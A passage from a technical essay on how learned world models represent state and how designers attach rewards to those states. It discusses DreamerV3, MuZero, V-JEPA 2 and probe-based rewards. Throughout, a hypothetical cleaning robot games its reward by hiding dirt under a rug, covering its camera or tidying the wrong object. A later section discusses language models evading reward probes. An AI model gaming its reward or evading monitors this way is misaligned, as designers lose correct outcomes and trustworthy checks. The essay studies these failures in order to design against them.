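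The guarantee is much weaker if the designer knows only that the rewards and transition probabilities are within ε of each other. The bound for N states is then 2ε(1 + γ(N − 1))/(1 − γ)³. With 100 states and the same γ, the bound is uninformative unless ε is below about 0.00006. These bounds are for the worst case, and a particular agent may do far better. But the theorem gives no useful guarantee for an encoder that looks accurate to within a few percent. The error in the rug example is much larger, since the encoder merges a house that deserves the full reward with one that deserves none.

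### The cleaning robot in numbers

Suppose the invented robot from earlier faces one patch of visible dirt and has time for one action. Cleaning succeeds with probability 0.8 and carries a penalty of 0.2 for energy and time. Pushing the dirt under the rug succeeds with probability 0.95 and carries a penalty of 0.05. The latent state records only whether dirt is visible, and the reward mapping returns 1 for no visible dirt and 0 otherwise. The designer wants the dirt gone, so the true value counts 1 only if the dirt has left the house.

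| Action | Probability that no dirt is visible afterwards | Cost | Expected reward from the state | True expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Hide | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 | −0.05 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A robot that maximises its reward hides the dirt, which is the worst of the three actions. Its model correctly predicts what it will see, and its state correctly represents the visible dirt.

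No mapping on this state makes cleaning the best of the three actions. Let a be the reward for no visible dirt and b the reward for visible dirt. Cleaning then earns 0.8a + 0.2b − 0.2, and hiding earns 0.95a + 0.05b − 0.05. Cleaning earns more than hiding only if b is greater than a + 1, so the designer would have to reward visible dirt more than no visible dirt. (Cleaning fails more often than hiding, so it would receive the higher reward more often.) But a robot that does nothing would then earn b for certain, which is more than it gets for cleaning.

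Adding an entry for dirt under the rug solves the problem. The mapping can now return 1 only if there is no dirt in either place, so hiding earns −0.05 and cleaning still earns 0.60. Recording the size and exact position of the visible dirt would not help, because no dirt is visible after either action succeeds. An entry for dirt in the bin would also work. It might be better in a house with other hiding places, such as under a sofa, because the designer wouldn't need to think of them all.

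The designer could instead leave the state unchanged and penalise the robot for hiding dirt. An extra penalty of more than 0.30 would make cleaning score higher than hiding. But that requires recognising when the robot hides dirt, and a robot that finds another way to get dirt out of sight escapes the penalty.

The new entry will sometimes be wrong. If it registers hidden dirt with probability q and never raises a false alarm, hiding earns 0.95(1 − q) − 0.05. Cleaning earns more than hiding once q exceeds about 0.32, so even a poor detector gets the robot to clean. Making hiding earn less than doing nothing requires a q above about 0.95. With q at 0.9, a robot that can't clean because its bin is full would still push the dirt under the rug. The accuracy a state needs therefore depends on which alternatives the agent will have, and the designer may not know them all in advance.

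### What different training objectives keep

The entries of a learned latent state result from what the training objective rewards or penalises. The three designs that Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested cover the main options. DreamerV3 learns to reconstruct its observations and to predict reward. TD-MPC2 learns from reward and value without reconstructing observations. LeWM learns only to predict its own future latent states.

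A state that can reconstruct the whole image has presumably lost little of it, but the missing part may include a small object that the reward needs, because the image error is a sum over pixels. In an image of 64 by 64 pixels, a crumb that covers four of them accounts for about 0.1 percent of the total, even if the reward depends on that crumb. According to *TaskSense* (2026), keeping the whole scene becomes inefficient when the objects that matter fill only a small part of the image, and task performance then drops substantially.

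*StarWM* (Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues, 2026) includes a test that shows how reconstruction uses the state's capacity. A geometric figure appears in front of random video backgrounds. The agent's actions change the figure's colour, shape and size, but its position jumps at random at every step, so knowing the position doesn't help predict anything. There is no reward. The researchers trained probes (small separate networks) to recover each property from the latent state, first straight after encoding and then after 15 imagined steps without new images.

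DreamerV3 encoded the useless position almost perfectly because it needed the position to rebuild the image. Its record of the shape, which the agent's actions controlled, collapsed over the 15 steps. Zhang and colleagues' own model uses an attention mechanism to choose which parts of the image the state has to account for. They train that mechanism on what the agent can control and what stays predictable over time. This model kept colour, shape and size almost perfectly and dropped most of the position. It kept the position too in a variant where the object moved predictably.

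Selecting in this way can discard things the reward needs, because things that matter can also move without the agent's action, such as dirt that a dog brings in. Zhang and colleagues report that their model tracks passively moving, task-relevant objects better when reward prediction also guides the attention. *Segment to Focus* (2026) shows the effect of a hard selection. When the reconstruction error covered only a masked region around the agent, the model stopped representing what lay outside it, and everything there became a blurry texture. The method removes distractions as intended, but if the mask left out the rug, the model would stop representing the rug too.

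A model can also learn only what it needs to predict reward and value. The value equivalence principle, which Grimm and colleagues proposed in 2020, describes what such a model has to get right. As *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) puts it, the principle characterises when two models give identical Bellman updates. A Bellman update improves a guess v about how much each state is worth. For a policy π, it replaces v(s) with

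R(s, π(s)) + γ Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, π(s)) v(s′).

Two models are value equivalent for a chosen set of policies and guesses if this formula gives the same result under both, even if the models differ in every other way.

In the rug example, "everything else" may include whether dirt is hidden. Suppose the reward counts only visible dirt, so every guess v gives a clean house and a house with hidden dirt the same worth. In the true model, hiding the dirt leads to a house with hidden dirt with probability 0.95, while in a false model, hiding destroys the dirt with the same probability. Both models give hiding the same update, because they assign the same probability to states with the same worth. Training this way gives the agent no reason to prefer the true model. If the reward had counted hidden dirt, the updates would differ and training could correct the false model.

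Some world models learn by predicting embeddings, the vectors that an encoder produces, instead of pixels or rewards. The model predicts its next latent state and compares it with the one the encoder computes from the next observation. Designers add something to rule out the useless constant state that Zhu described. LeWM uses a regulariser that forces the latent states to spread out. *Contrastive World Models* (2026) starts from Dreamer and replaces reconstruction with an objective that ties the latent state to features of small patches in future images. In both cases, training encourages the latent state to keep what helps predict future features, but those features may not include what a designer will later want to reward.

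Probes on simulated robot tasks suggest what a compressed state can miss. *LeWorldModel* (2026), the paper on LeWM, found that LeWM did well on a block's position but had trouble with its orientation, as did the two methods it was compared with. *PhyLatent* (2026) measured how well a linear probe could recover the physical state of a cube-moving task, using R², which is 1 for perfect recovery, 0 for doing no better than always guessing the average, and negative for doing worse. LeWM's latent state scored 0.744. A version also trained on physical quantities scored 0.874, but some improvement was to be expected because those quantities were related to what the probe measured.

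The difference was larger when labelled examples were scarce. With 1 percent of the probe's training data, LeWM scored 0.268 and the other version 0.610. The designer of a reward mapping often has few labelled states too, so a fact that is present in the compressed state but hard to extract may be of little use.

### Compressing with a faulty reward

Value equivalence raises the worry that if an agent compresses its state to predict a faulty reward, it will discard the facts that would expose the fault. Someone who later noticed the dirt under the rug could not correct the reward mapping to include it, because the state would have no entry for it.

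The argument is right about what training doesn't require the state to keep, but it applies only when the reward is faulty because it ignores something. If the reward mistakenly increased with the amount of dirt under the rug, training would push the state to record that dirt. In the boat race described earlier, a state trained to predict points would have to track the targets, but perhaps not whether the boat was getting closer to the finish.

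The ignored fact must also have no effect on later rewards. Suppose a visitor kicks the rug aside with probability 0.01 per step, and any dirt this exposes stays on the floor. The robot gets a reward of 1 for every step without visible dirt. With γ = 0.9, a clean house has a value of 10 and a house with hidden dirt about 9.2, so a model must distinguish them to predict value accurately. If the probability is 0.001, the hidden dirt lowers the value by less than 0.1, and an imperfect network could easily miss the difference. A model that predicts only the immediate reward does not need to distinguish the two houses at either probability.

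Networks often keep information that their objective doesn't need, but *What Can Latent World Models Know?* (Tan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence that training can remove it. The world model received camera images, the position of a robot's gripper and the force on its wrist, all from recordings of real robots. Before any training, a linear probe could recover the current force from the network's state with an R² of 0.91, because the force was one of the inputs. After the model was trained to predict only future embeddings, the R² was −0.16. When it also had to predict the force and the gripper's position, the R² was 0.88.

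That experiment had an incomplete objective but no faulty reward, so it supports the argument only indirectly. A direct test would be to train the same model on the rug task twice, once with the reward that doesn't count hidden dirt and once with the correct reward, and compare how well a probe recovers the hidden dirt.

Most agents also have more than one objective. DreamerV3 has to reconstruct its images whatever the reward is, so a faulty reward alone shouldn't erase something the images show. The argument is strongest for models that learn only from reward and value. Designers are rarely sure of the reward, so they have good reason to train the state on something else as well.

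### Why prediction needs something to reveal the outcome

Training the model to predict observations is the usual candidate for keeping what the reward needs in the state. Everitt and colleagues noted that this requires some possible future observation to reveal the outcome. The limit arises because the training error depends only on the probabilities that the model assigns to future observations. For example, one history might end with dirt under the rug and another without it. If each sequence of actions would lead to the same probabilities of future observation sequences after both histories, a state that merges them predicts as well as one that keeps them separate. More data or a larger network won't change this, because merging them adds no error for training to reduce.

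If observations rarely reveal the dirt, remembering it reduces prediction error only slightly. Suppose half the rugs in the training data hide dirt and someone lifts a rug once every 100 steps. A model that ignores what is under the rugs can only guess, at 50:50 odds, what a lifted rug will show. Each guess adds one bit of prediction error, or 0.01 bits per step on average. A model that remembers the dirt avoids this error, but with so small a gain, the dirt has to compete with all the other details of the images for space in the compressed state. If nobody lifts a rug in the recordings, the gain is zero, even though somebody could have.

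Tan and colleagues' main experiment tested this. In their simulator, PokeWorld, a robot finger pushes objects that look identical but differ in mass, drag and stiffness (how hard they push back on contact). Stiffness hardly affects how an object moves, so the images reveal almost nothing about it, but it does affect the peak force on the finger. The researchers trained models that differed only in which sensor readings they received and which they had to predict, then used a linear probe to recover the stiffness from each model's state.

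| The model receives | The model predicts | R² for stiffness |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Embeddings | −0.03 |
| Images, finger motion, touch | Embeddings | −0.01 |
| Images | Embeddings, touch | 0.43 |
| Images, finger motion, touch | Embeddings, finger motion, touch | 0.50 |

Training the model to predict the touch sensor's readings made stiffness easier to recover from its state, even when the model never received those readings, whereas receiving them without having to predict them had no effect. A separate network trained to estimate stiffness from the same sensor data reached 0.78, so the data contained more information about stiffness than could be recovered from any of the states. When the touch error excluded moments of contact, stiffness could no longer be recovered. The model still predicted touch, but only at times when the readings contained no information about stiffness.

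Predicting further ahead also helps a model retain position and velocity. An object's velocity has little effect on the next image but a much larger effect on the image 16 steps later. In models that used only images, adding predictions at 4 and 16 steps to the usual next-step prediction raised the R² for position from 0.05 to 0.90 and for velocity from 0.11 to 0.35. With a weaker regulariser, the R² rose from 0.85 to 0.99 for position and from 0.30 to 0.64 for velocity.

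So the cleaning robot's designer could put a pressure sensor under the rug during training and make the model predict its readings. The model wouldn't need the sensor as an input, so the designer could remove the sensor before the robot goes into people's homes. This can work only if the robot's other observations give some evidence about the hidden dirt, for example because it watched the dirt go under the rug. Having people occasionally lift the rug during training would serve the same purpose as the sensor.

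Tan and colleagues caution that a low R² means only that a linear probe couldn't recover a quantity, which the states may still encode nonlinearly. Drag was hard to recover from the states, yet the best-equipped model's forecasts of how far an object would glide depended on drag almost exactly as the physics requires. In another model, the probe recovered drag almost perfectly, but the model wrongly forecast that objects would glide further with more drag. A simple reward mapping may therefore miss something that the model uses, and a mapping that reads the present state correctly may still score an imagined future incorrectly. The models had only about five million parameters, and larger ones may keep more information by default.

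### Hidden objects that the predictor drops

Dirt under a rug was visible and then disappeared from view. In *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) tested what video world models keep in such cases. They mainly tested V-JEPA 2, which has an encoder that turns a video clip into features and a predictor that fills in the features of parts it can't see. They rendered pairs of scenes that differed only in whether a ball was still present in a hidden region. The predictor filled in that region, and they checked which scene its prediction was closer to.

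Just after a moving ball went out of sight, one version of the model made predictions that were closer to the scene with the ball than to the scene without it in 92 percent of cases. About a quarter of a second later, this fell to 0 percent. Two other sizes of the model behaved similarly. The three versions kept the ball more often when it had stopped before disappearing, but still in only 13 to 41 percent of scenes on average. Copying the last visible features would have scored 97 to 98 percent. A faint trace of the moving ball remained in the predictions, but it was too weak to make them closer to the scene with the ball.

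The encoder's features still contained information about the ball when it was hidden. In a test where a box closed over the ball, a probe on these features identified the box's contents with an accuracy of 0.91 to 1.00 throughout the 3.5-second test. The same probe applied to the predictor's output found the ball in 2 percent of scenes after half a second and in none after that.

It therefore matters which states the reward mapping takes as input. When a policy trains in imagination, the rewards come from predicted states. A designer could fit a mapping to the encoder's states, confirm that it detects hidden dirt there, and then apply it to imagined states from which the dirt has vanished. The agent would then get the same reward for hiding the dirt as for removing it. Improving the encoder or the mapping would not help, because the fault would lie in the predictor. The V-JEPA 2 results show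 only that such a gap between encoder and predictor can occur. Xie and Alanwar used rendered scenes, did not test the version of the model that takes actions into account, and did not reward an agent.

They also found that training can close the gap. They trained the predictor for 3,000 more steps on artificial scenes with containers, leaving the encoder unchanged, and the measured rate at which it kept the ball in the box rose from 0.05 to 1.00. Xie and Alanwar describe what it learned as a prior, a general expectation that things stay in containers. A predictor trained instead on natural video in which regions disappeared partway through kept a moving ball for 1.1 seconds, but then mostly placed it where it had last been visible, as if it had stopped.

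The standard benchmark IntPhys-2019 would have been a poor guide to any of this. It tests whether a model finds physically impossible videos more surprising than possible ones, and the original model scored 84.2 percent even though it lost hidden objects almost at once. The container training raised the score to 93.3 percent, but so did training without any containers. A designer who needs the state to retain what is under the rug has to test whether the states that the reward mapping will read contain that fact.

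## Attaching a reward to the learned state

Even when the latent state contains the information needed for the reward, the designer has to turn its unlabelled numbers into a reward. Hibbard assumed a procedure that would match a written specification to the finished model. Current systems use examples instead. Some fit a network to recorded rewards, some compare the current latent state with the one produced by an image of the goal, and some train a small classifier on labelled states. The examples determine what the reward measures, and they never cover every state the agent can reach.

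### Predicting recorded rewards

DreamerV3, one of the designs that Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested, learns its reward mapping from rewards that the environment has already delivered. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, describe how it works. The latent state has a memory part h and a random part z. At each step, the agent updates the memory from the previous state and its last action a:

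hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

The encoder then draws zₜ from a probability distribution that depends on hₜ and the new observation. A separate network, the dynamics predictor, learns to approximate this distribution from hₜ alone, so the model can keep generating states without new observations.

The reward predictor is a small network that takes hₜ and zₜ as inputs. Its loss is −ln p(rₜ | hₜ, zₜ), which is small when the network gave a high probability to the reward rₜ that the environment delivered. The network outputs a probability for each of a fixed set of reward values. These values lie further apart as they get larger, so the same design can handle both tiny and huge rewards. If a recorded reward falls between two values, training divides it between them. For example, if the neighbouring values are 0 and 2, a reward of 0.5 counts as 75 percent 0 and 25 percent 2. The predicted reward is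 the average of all the values, weighted by their probabilities. Hafner and colleagues set the predictor's output weights to zero at the start, because random weights could produce large imaginary rewards that delayed learning.

The policy then trains on imagined sequences. Each one begins from a state in a recorded run and continues for 16 steps. At every step the policy chooses an action, the memory updates, and the dynamics predictor supplies z in place of the encoder. The reward predictor scores each imagined state, and another network, the critic, estimates the total reward still to come. DreamerV3 combines the two into an estimated return:

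Rₜ = rₜ + γcₜ((1 − λ)vₜ + λRₜ₊₁)

Here rₜ is the predicted reward, vₜ is the critic's estimate, and cₜ is 0 if the episode has ended and 1 otherwise. The setting λ, between 0 and 1, controls how much the return relies on later imagined steps rather than the critic. Training makes an action more likely if its return is higher than the critic's estimate, and less likely if it is lower.

DreamerV3 relies heavily on its critic because it imagines only 16 steps ahead and uses a discount factor γ of 0.997. If the reward were the same at every step forever, those 16 steps would contribute only about 5 percent of the discounted total, and the critic would have to estimate the rest. The critic learns mostly from predicted rewards, so an error in the reward predictor can distort the policy both directly and through the critic. As a partial safeguard, Hafner and colleagues also train the critic, at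 a lower weight, on recorded runs and the rewards recorded in them.

Training the policy changes only the policy's weights. Errors in predicting reward adjust the encoder, but they push it towards states from which the recorded rewards are easier to predict. Unlike when Africa and Ting's language models graded themselves, nothing pushes the encoder towards states that score highly. Hafner and colleagues tested how much the latent state depends on the reward by blocking either the training signal from reward and value or the one from reconstructing images. Performance depended mostly on reconstruction. A designer could therefore attach a new reward predictor to the same kind of state, provided that reconstruction had preserved the facts the predictor needs.

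Labelling takes no extra work in a game, because the game already computes the rewards. Hafner and colleagues used the same settings on more than 150 tasks and trained each agent on a single graphics processor. In the video game *Minecraft*, the agent received rewards only for reaching 12 milestones that lead up to a diamond, and every trained agent found diamonds within 100 million steps. Each agent kept playing while it learned, so if its policy moved towards states that the predictor overrated, the game's real rewards were added to the recordings and later training could correct the predictor.

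### Learning the reward from a fixed set of recordings

Running a partly trained policy on a real robot can be slow or dangerous. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) therefore trained a successor, Dreamer 4, without letting it play *Minecraft* itself. It learned from 2,541 hours of the game played by contractors. The recordings included a log of game events, which the researchers used to label whether and when a player completed each of 20 tasks. These labels served as the rewards.

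Training had three phases. The world model first learned to predict the videos from the players' actions. The researchers then added inputs that specify the task and trained two more outputs, one that imitates the players' actions and one that predicts reward. From each state, the reward output predicts the rewards for the current step and the next eight. In the last phase, the researchers trained the policy and a critic on imagined sequences while keeping the world model and the reward output fixed.

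Half of the training clips showed a player completing a task, because such moments would otherwise be rare. The researchers used these clips to train the reward predictor but not to train video prediction, to avoid what they call "optimistic generations". A world model trained mostly on successes would presumably predict success too often, and even a perfect reward predictor would then reward the agent for plans that fail. The researchers also prevented the video predictions from depending directly on the task, and penalised the policy for moving far from the imitated behaviour.

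Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap then let the agent play 1,000 hour-long episodes in the real game. It made a stone pickaxe in more than 90 percent of them and an iron pickaxe in 29 percent, and it found a diamond in 0.7 percent. Training in imagination improved on imitation alone, especially for the harder items. Since these scores came from the real game, they show that the predicted rewards were accurate enough to improve real play, but not whether the reward predictor, the world model or the policy caused the many failures to find a diamond.

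Nothing corrects Dreamer 4's reward predictor on states that only the new policy reaches. Some of its inputs are also unreliable. The world model can use only the last 9.6 seconds, and the researchers report that items in the imagined inventory sometimes look unclear or change over time. If an item changed into the one the task required, the reward predictor might score this as a success. Training used 256 to 1,024 of Google's specialised chips, although most of the work of building such a system goes into the world model rather than the reward.

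### A state trained only for reward, value and policy

MuZero, a game-playing program from 2019, has no image reconstruction. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, train all its parts together to predict three things: the reward, the value, and the policy, which here means the probability of choosing each move. The loss for one training example is

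Σₖ (reward error + value error + policy error) + c‖θ‖²

where k counts the steps that the model predicts ahead, up to five, and the last term discourages large network weights θ. The target for the reward is the one that the game delivered. The target for the policy comes from a search that MuZero carried out during play. The target for the value is the final result in board games, and in Atari games it is the sum of the next few rewards and a search-based estimate of the rest.

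To choose a move, MuZero searches a tree of possible futures. It turns the observations so far into a latent state, then predicts the reward and the next latent state for a candidate action. It repeats this from each new state. The search combines the rewards predicted along each path with the value predicted at its end. MuZero matched its predecessor AlphaZero at chess, Go and shogi, despite using a learned model in place of the rules AlphaZero was given. In Atari games, more search stopped helping after about 100 simulated paths per move. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest this may be because the learned model was less accurate for Atari.

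MuZero's training does not require its latent state to match the true state of the game or contain enough information to redraw the screen. This is fine for winning games, but the state may omit facts needed to reward a different outcome, so a designer who later wanted to do that might have to retrain the whole model.

DreamerV3 fits its reward predictor to states whose random part came from the encoder, but then applies it to imagined states. These may lose facts that the encoder's states still hold, as happened in Xie and Alanwar's tests with hidden objects. MuZero has an advantage here because it encodes only the observations at the start of each training example, predicts all the later states, and fits their predicted rewards to the rewards the game delivered. If the predicted states lose something that affects the recorded rewards, the loss penalises this. However, MuZero's search also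 considers moves that were not made in the recordings, and the states they lead to have no recorded reward.

### What a recorded reward measures

In these games, the program that runs the game also computes the reward, so the labels match the score the designer chose. A house has no such program, so the cleaning robot's labels would have to come from a dirt detector or from people who look at the floor. The reward predictor would then learn to predict the detector's readings or the people's judgments.

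The kind of labeling error matters more than the number of errors. Suppose people mislabel a random 10 percent of floors. With enough data, a good predictor will return about 0.9 for clean floors and 0.1 for dirty ones. The robot still gets more reward for a clean floor, although the difference has shrunk from 1 to 0.8. Now suppose people never look under the rug but otherwise label floors correctly. The predictor will learn to give the full reward when dirt is hidden there, and more labels of this kind will only reinforce the error.

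A recorded reward can also bring back the problem that belief-based rewards were meant to solve. Suppose the recordings include times when something covered the camera and the detector reported no dirt. A predictor fitted to them will learn that covering the camera brings reward. This may happen even when the latent state represents the dirt correctly, because the predictor can use that same state to recognise that the camera is covered. The resulting reward is computed from the agent's beliefs, but it predicts an observation-based reward and so has the same weakness.

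The essay *Reward Function Design* discusses a similar difficulty in animals. Evolution could build a detector that penalises the sight of a big spider, but it had no direct way to detect that an animal merely believes a spider is nearby. If only the sight brought a penalty, the animal could avoid the penalty by closing its eyes. The essay suggests that brains contain a learned predictor that comes before the reward and generalises from spiders in view to spiders the animal only believes are there, so that the belief also brings a penalty.

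The robot's designer could copy this by fitting the reward predictor only to recordings made with a clear camera view, then using its output as the reward at all times. As the covered-camera example showed, this fails if the belief state stores unseen dirt in different entries from visible dirt. People could guard against that by covering the camera on purpose, checking the floor by hand and adding the correct labels.

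### Distance to a picture of the goal

A designer can avoid reward labels by showing the agent a picture of the finished task. The encoder turns the picture into a goal embedding, and the agent looks for actions that will bring its latent state close to that embedding. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) applies this method to robot arms using V-JEPA 2-AC, a version of its video model that takes actions as input.

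The developers kept V-JEPA 2's encoder fixed and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm under human control. They used the arm's recorded positions, but no information about the task or whether the person had succeeded. The predictor learned to forecast the embedding of the next video frame. To plan T steps ahead, the robot searches for the actions that minimise

E(a₁, …, a_T) = ‖P(a₁, …, a_T; s, z) − z_g‖₁

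where s is the current position of the arm, z the embedding of the current frame, P the predicted embedding after the actions, and z_g the goal embedding. The double bars with the subscript 1 mean that the robot adds up the absolute differences between corresponding entries. Each embedding has about 360,000 entries, arranged in a 16 by 16 grid that covers the image. The negative of E plays the role of the reward.

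The search uses the cross-entropy method. The robot samples 800 actions at random, computes E for each, and keeps the best ones. It then samples 800 more from a distribution centred on those, and repeats this for ten rounds. After carrying out the resulting action, it takes a new image and starts again. In the robot experiments, it planned only one action ahead, and each action took 16 seconds to compute.

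The developers tested the arm in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. They compared V-JEPA 2-AC with Octo, a robot policy that imitates demonstrations and also accepts a goal image. They ran ten trials per task in each laboratory, so each trial accounts for 5 percentage points in the averages below.

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
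| Grasp a cup / a box | 15% / 0% | 65% / 25% |
| Move while holding a cup / a box | 15% / 70% | 75% / 75% |
| Pick up and place a cup / a box | 15% / 10% | 80% / 65% |

Distance to an embedding can evidently guide a real robot through short tasks. But to have the robot pick up and place an object, someone had to divide the task into three stages and provide a picture of each: the arm holding the object, the object near its destination, and the final arrangement. The robot pursued each picture for a fixed number of steps. The developers also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well. In one test, the distance was smallest for a move only about half as long as the correct one, though a robot can make up the difference by planning again after every action.

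V-JEPA 2-AC encodes each frame separately, so its goal distance depends on a belief state only in a weak sense. A picture of the goal held in front of the camera would produce an embedding close to the goal embedding, and it would fool a reward computed from pixels in the same way. The frame also contains nothing about the past. A photograph of a clean floor looks the same whether or not there is dirt under the rug, so it doesn't specify which of the two the designer wants. A latent state with memory could distinguish them, but the designer would then need to produce a goal state with the right history as well as the right picture.

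### When the closest state is the wrong one

Even if the embedding contains everything relevant, the state closest to the goal embedding may not meet the goal. For example, a cleaning robot's embedding might have only three entries: the amount of dirt on the floor, a chair's distance in metres from its place in the goal photograph, and the difference in lighting from the photograph. The designer cares only about having a clean floor, as shown in the photograph. Since it was taken, someone has dropped crumbs, moved the chair two metres and partly closed the curtains. The robot can't reach the curtains and has enough battery for one job.

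| Plan | Dirt | Chair | Lighting | Distance to goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Clean the floor | 0 | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Push the chair back | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The robot pushes the chair back and leaves the crumbs. Its encoder, predictions and search all work correctly. With a full battery it would do both jobs, so a test under easy conditions wouldn't reveal the problem.

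Multiplying the dirt entry by any number above 2 would make cleaning the better plan. A new photograph with the chair in its present place would also work, until someone moved another object. In a real embedding, no single entry stands for dirt, and the encoder's developer never chose how strongly each object should affect the distance. The photograph is effectively the only label, so a bad choice of photograph makes the whole objective wrong.

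Plain distance also ignores how hard it is to get from one state to another. A robot on the wrong side of a wall may be close to its goal in the embedding but have a long way to go. In *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models*, Destrade, Bounou and colleagues (2026) trained the embedding so that the distance between two states approximates how hard it is to get from one to the other, and planning on simple control tasks improved considerably. In *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) changed what the embedding contains by also training the model to infer which action led from one state to the next and to match the robot's physical position and motion. It succeeded in 98 percent of trials at pushing a block into place and 87 percent at moving a cube. These changes make a goal easier to reach, but neither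 trains the robot to treat the chair as unimportant.

Designers must also choose which predicted states to compare with the goal. V-JEPA 2-AC uses only the last one. *UniJEPA* (2026) adds up the squared distances to the goal over every step of the plan, which favours plans that get close early. The robot may then reject a plan that first takes it away from the goal, such as fetching a broom from another room. *RoboJEPA* (2026) uses the same frozen encoder and kind of search as V-JEPA 2-AC, but trains the predictor on a large mixture of robot demonstrations. More data should improve its predictions of where actions lead, but the encoder still determines which differences from the goal image count most.

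### Classifiers on a frozen state

If the designer has labelled examples of states that do and don't meet the goal, a classifier can learn which differences matter. The simplest version is a linear probe, which earlier experiments used to find out what a state contains. As a reward, it computes

p = σ(w · x + b)

where x is the latent state, w holds one weight for each entry, b is a constant, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts w and b to minimise −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)], where the label y is 1 if the state meets the goal and 0 if it doesn't. The encoder stays frozen. The agent then receives p as its reward. In the chair example, a probe trained on clean and dirty rooms with chairs in many places could learn to give the chair almost no weight.

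Researchers have used such rewards mainly with language models, whose internal activations (the numbers that the network computes as it reads a text) serve as the state. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes linear probes that use these activations to estimate the probability that an answer meets a given criterion. A rubric, or marking scheme, combines the probabilities into a reward. Fitting the probe used for training took 500 answers with 3,766 labels, which cost about $2.43. A small number of labels can be enough because the language model has already learned most of what the judgement requires.

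*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), from the research company Goodfire, used probes to make a language model state fewer falsehoods. The researchers had Gemma-3-12B write long factual answers, and a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, searched the web and labelled the claims as supported or false. They trained one probe to find claims in the text and another to estimate whether a claim was false. When the second probe flagged a claim, Gemma had to keep, retract or correct it. Two further probes, also trained on Gemini's labels, estimated whether a retraction or a correction had dealt with the problem. Their output became part of the reward and was multiplied by scores for legibility and staying on topic, so a reply had to do reasonably well on all of them.

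The trained model, together with the probes that monitored its answers, made 58 percent fewer false claims than the original model. Only part of this reduction came from training on the reward, because the original model achieved roughly 31 percent with the same monitoring and inserted corrections. Of the 58 percentage points, 10 came from the trained model's unaided answers, 35 from how corrections inserted mid-answer changed what it wrote next, and 13 from the corrections themselves. The trained model made almost as many claims per answer as before, so it had not simply learned to say less.

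Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,818 on computing rewards for the first 300 training steps, and estimate that Gemini with web search would have cost $344,064. The probes were also better at judging corrections than Gemma was when asked for a written grade. When the researchers generated 256 candidate replies to each false claim and had each method pick the best, the probes' choices succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often than Gemma's. The activations therefore contained information about factual accuracy that was missing from the model's written grades.

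Any mistakes that Gemini makes consistently will pass into the probes. The evaluation might not reveal them, because Gemini also graded the final results with the same prompts and tools. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge this and checked many labels by hand. They also argue that a simple probe is less likely than a large reward model to learn a wrong rule that happens to fit a limited set of labels. But a simple probe can miss facts that the state encodes in a more complicated way, as Tan and colleagues found for an object's drag.

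A probe can also score well by detecting the wrong thing. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) warns of this for probes that predict whether a model's final answer will be correct while the model is still writing. A probe fitted directly to the final results may learn to recognise easy questions. It would often be right, but as a reward it would give similar scores to good and bad answers to the same question. That study instead trained the probe to match its estimate at each step to its estimate at the next, and compared only the last estimate to the actual result. This encourages the probe to follow how the answer develops. A designer can check any probe for this fault by measuring how well it ranks different answers to the same question.

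A model trained against a probe can learn to satisfy it without having the property that the designer meant the probe to detect. Prasad and colleagues therefore ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model, which processed the trained model's text. Training could change that text, but not the network that turned it into activations. They found no sign that the model evaded the probes in 360 training steps, but say that this might change with further optimisation. The probes' labelled examples all came from the original model's replies, so they don't include the new kinds of text that longer training might produce.

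The table compares the methods on the questions a designer has to settle before using one.

| Method | Source of labels | Effect of a wrong label | Main cost | States without labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward predictor on a reconstructing state (DreamerV3, Dreamer 4) | Recorded rewards or event logs | Random errors shrink differences in reward; consistent errors become part of the reward | World model training; labels are free in games but not in homes | Imagined states outside the recordings |
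| Reward predictor on a state trained for reward, value and policy (MuZero) | Recorded rewards | Same, and the state may also lose the facts needed to correct it | Training the whole model again for a new reward | Results of moves that nobody made |
| Distance to a goal embedding (V-JEPA 2-AC) | One or a few goal images | A bad image misdirects the whole task | Arranging goal images; search at every step | Everything except the goal images |
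| Probe on a frozen state | People or a stronger model | Consistent errors become part of the reward, and an evaluation by the same labeller can miss them | A few dollars to thousands, depending on the task | States unlike the labelled examples, including those that only the trained agent produces |

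## Pointing the reward at the outcome people care about

Suppose the cleaning robot's world model predicts accurately, and its latent state keeps everything about the house that matters. The designer still has to find the part of that state that represents a clean house. Labelled examples help, but people can only label what they notice and understand, and the model may represent the house with concepts that no person uses.

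### Values that refer to a person's own model

In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth (2020) imagines an AI that tries to learn what a person wants by showing them pictures of possible worlds and asking them to rank the worlds. One world includes a genocide in a country that gets little news coverage. The person would strongly prefer a world without it, but the pictures don't show it, so the person ranks the two worlds similarly. If a few pictures do show mass graves, the person ranks those worlds low, and the AI may learn to prefer genocides that stay out of the news.

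Wentworth argues that the obvious remedy, having the AI pursue what the person values instead of the person's estimate of it, is hard even to define. He represents the person as an agent with a utility function u and a causal model of the world with variables X. The agent chooses the action a that maximises the expected utility E[u(X) | a]. Most of the variables in X are latent, meaning the person infers them from sights and sounds and never observes them directly. Trees, cars and other people's happiness are all latent in this sense, so the inputs to u belong to the person's model.

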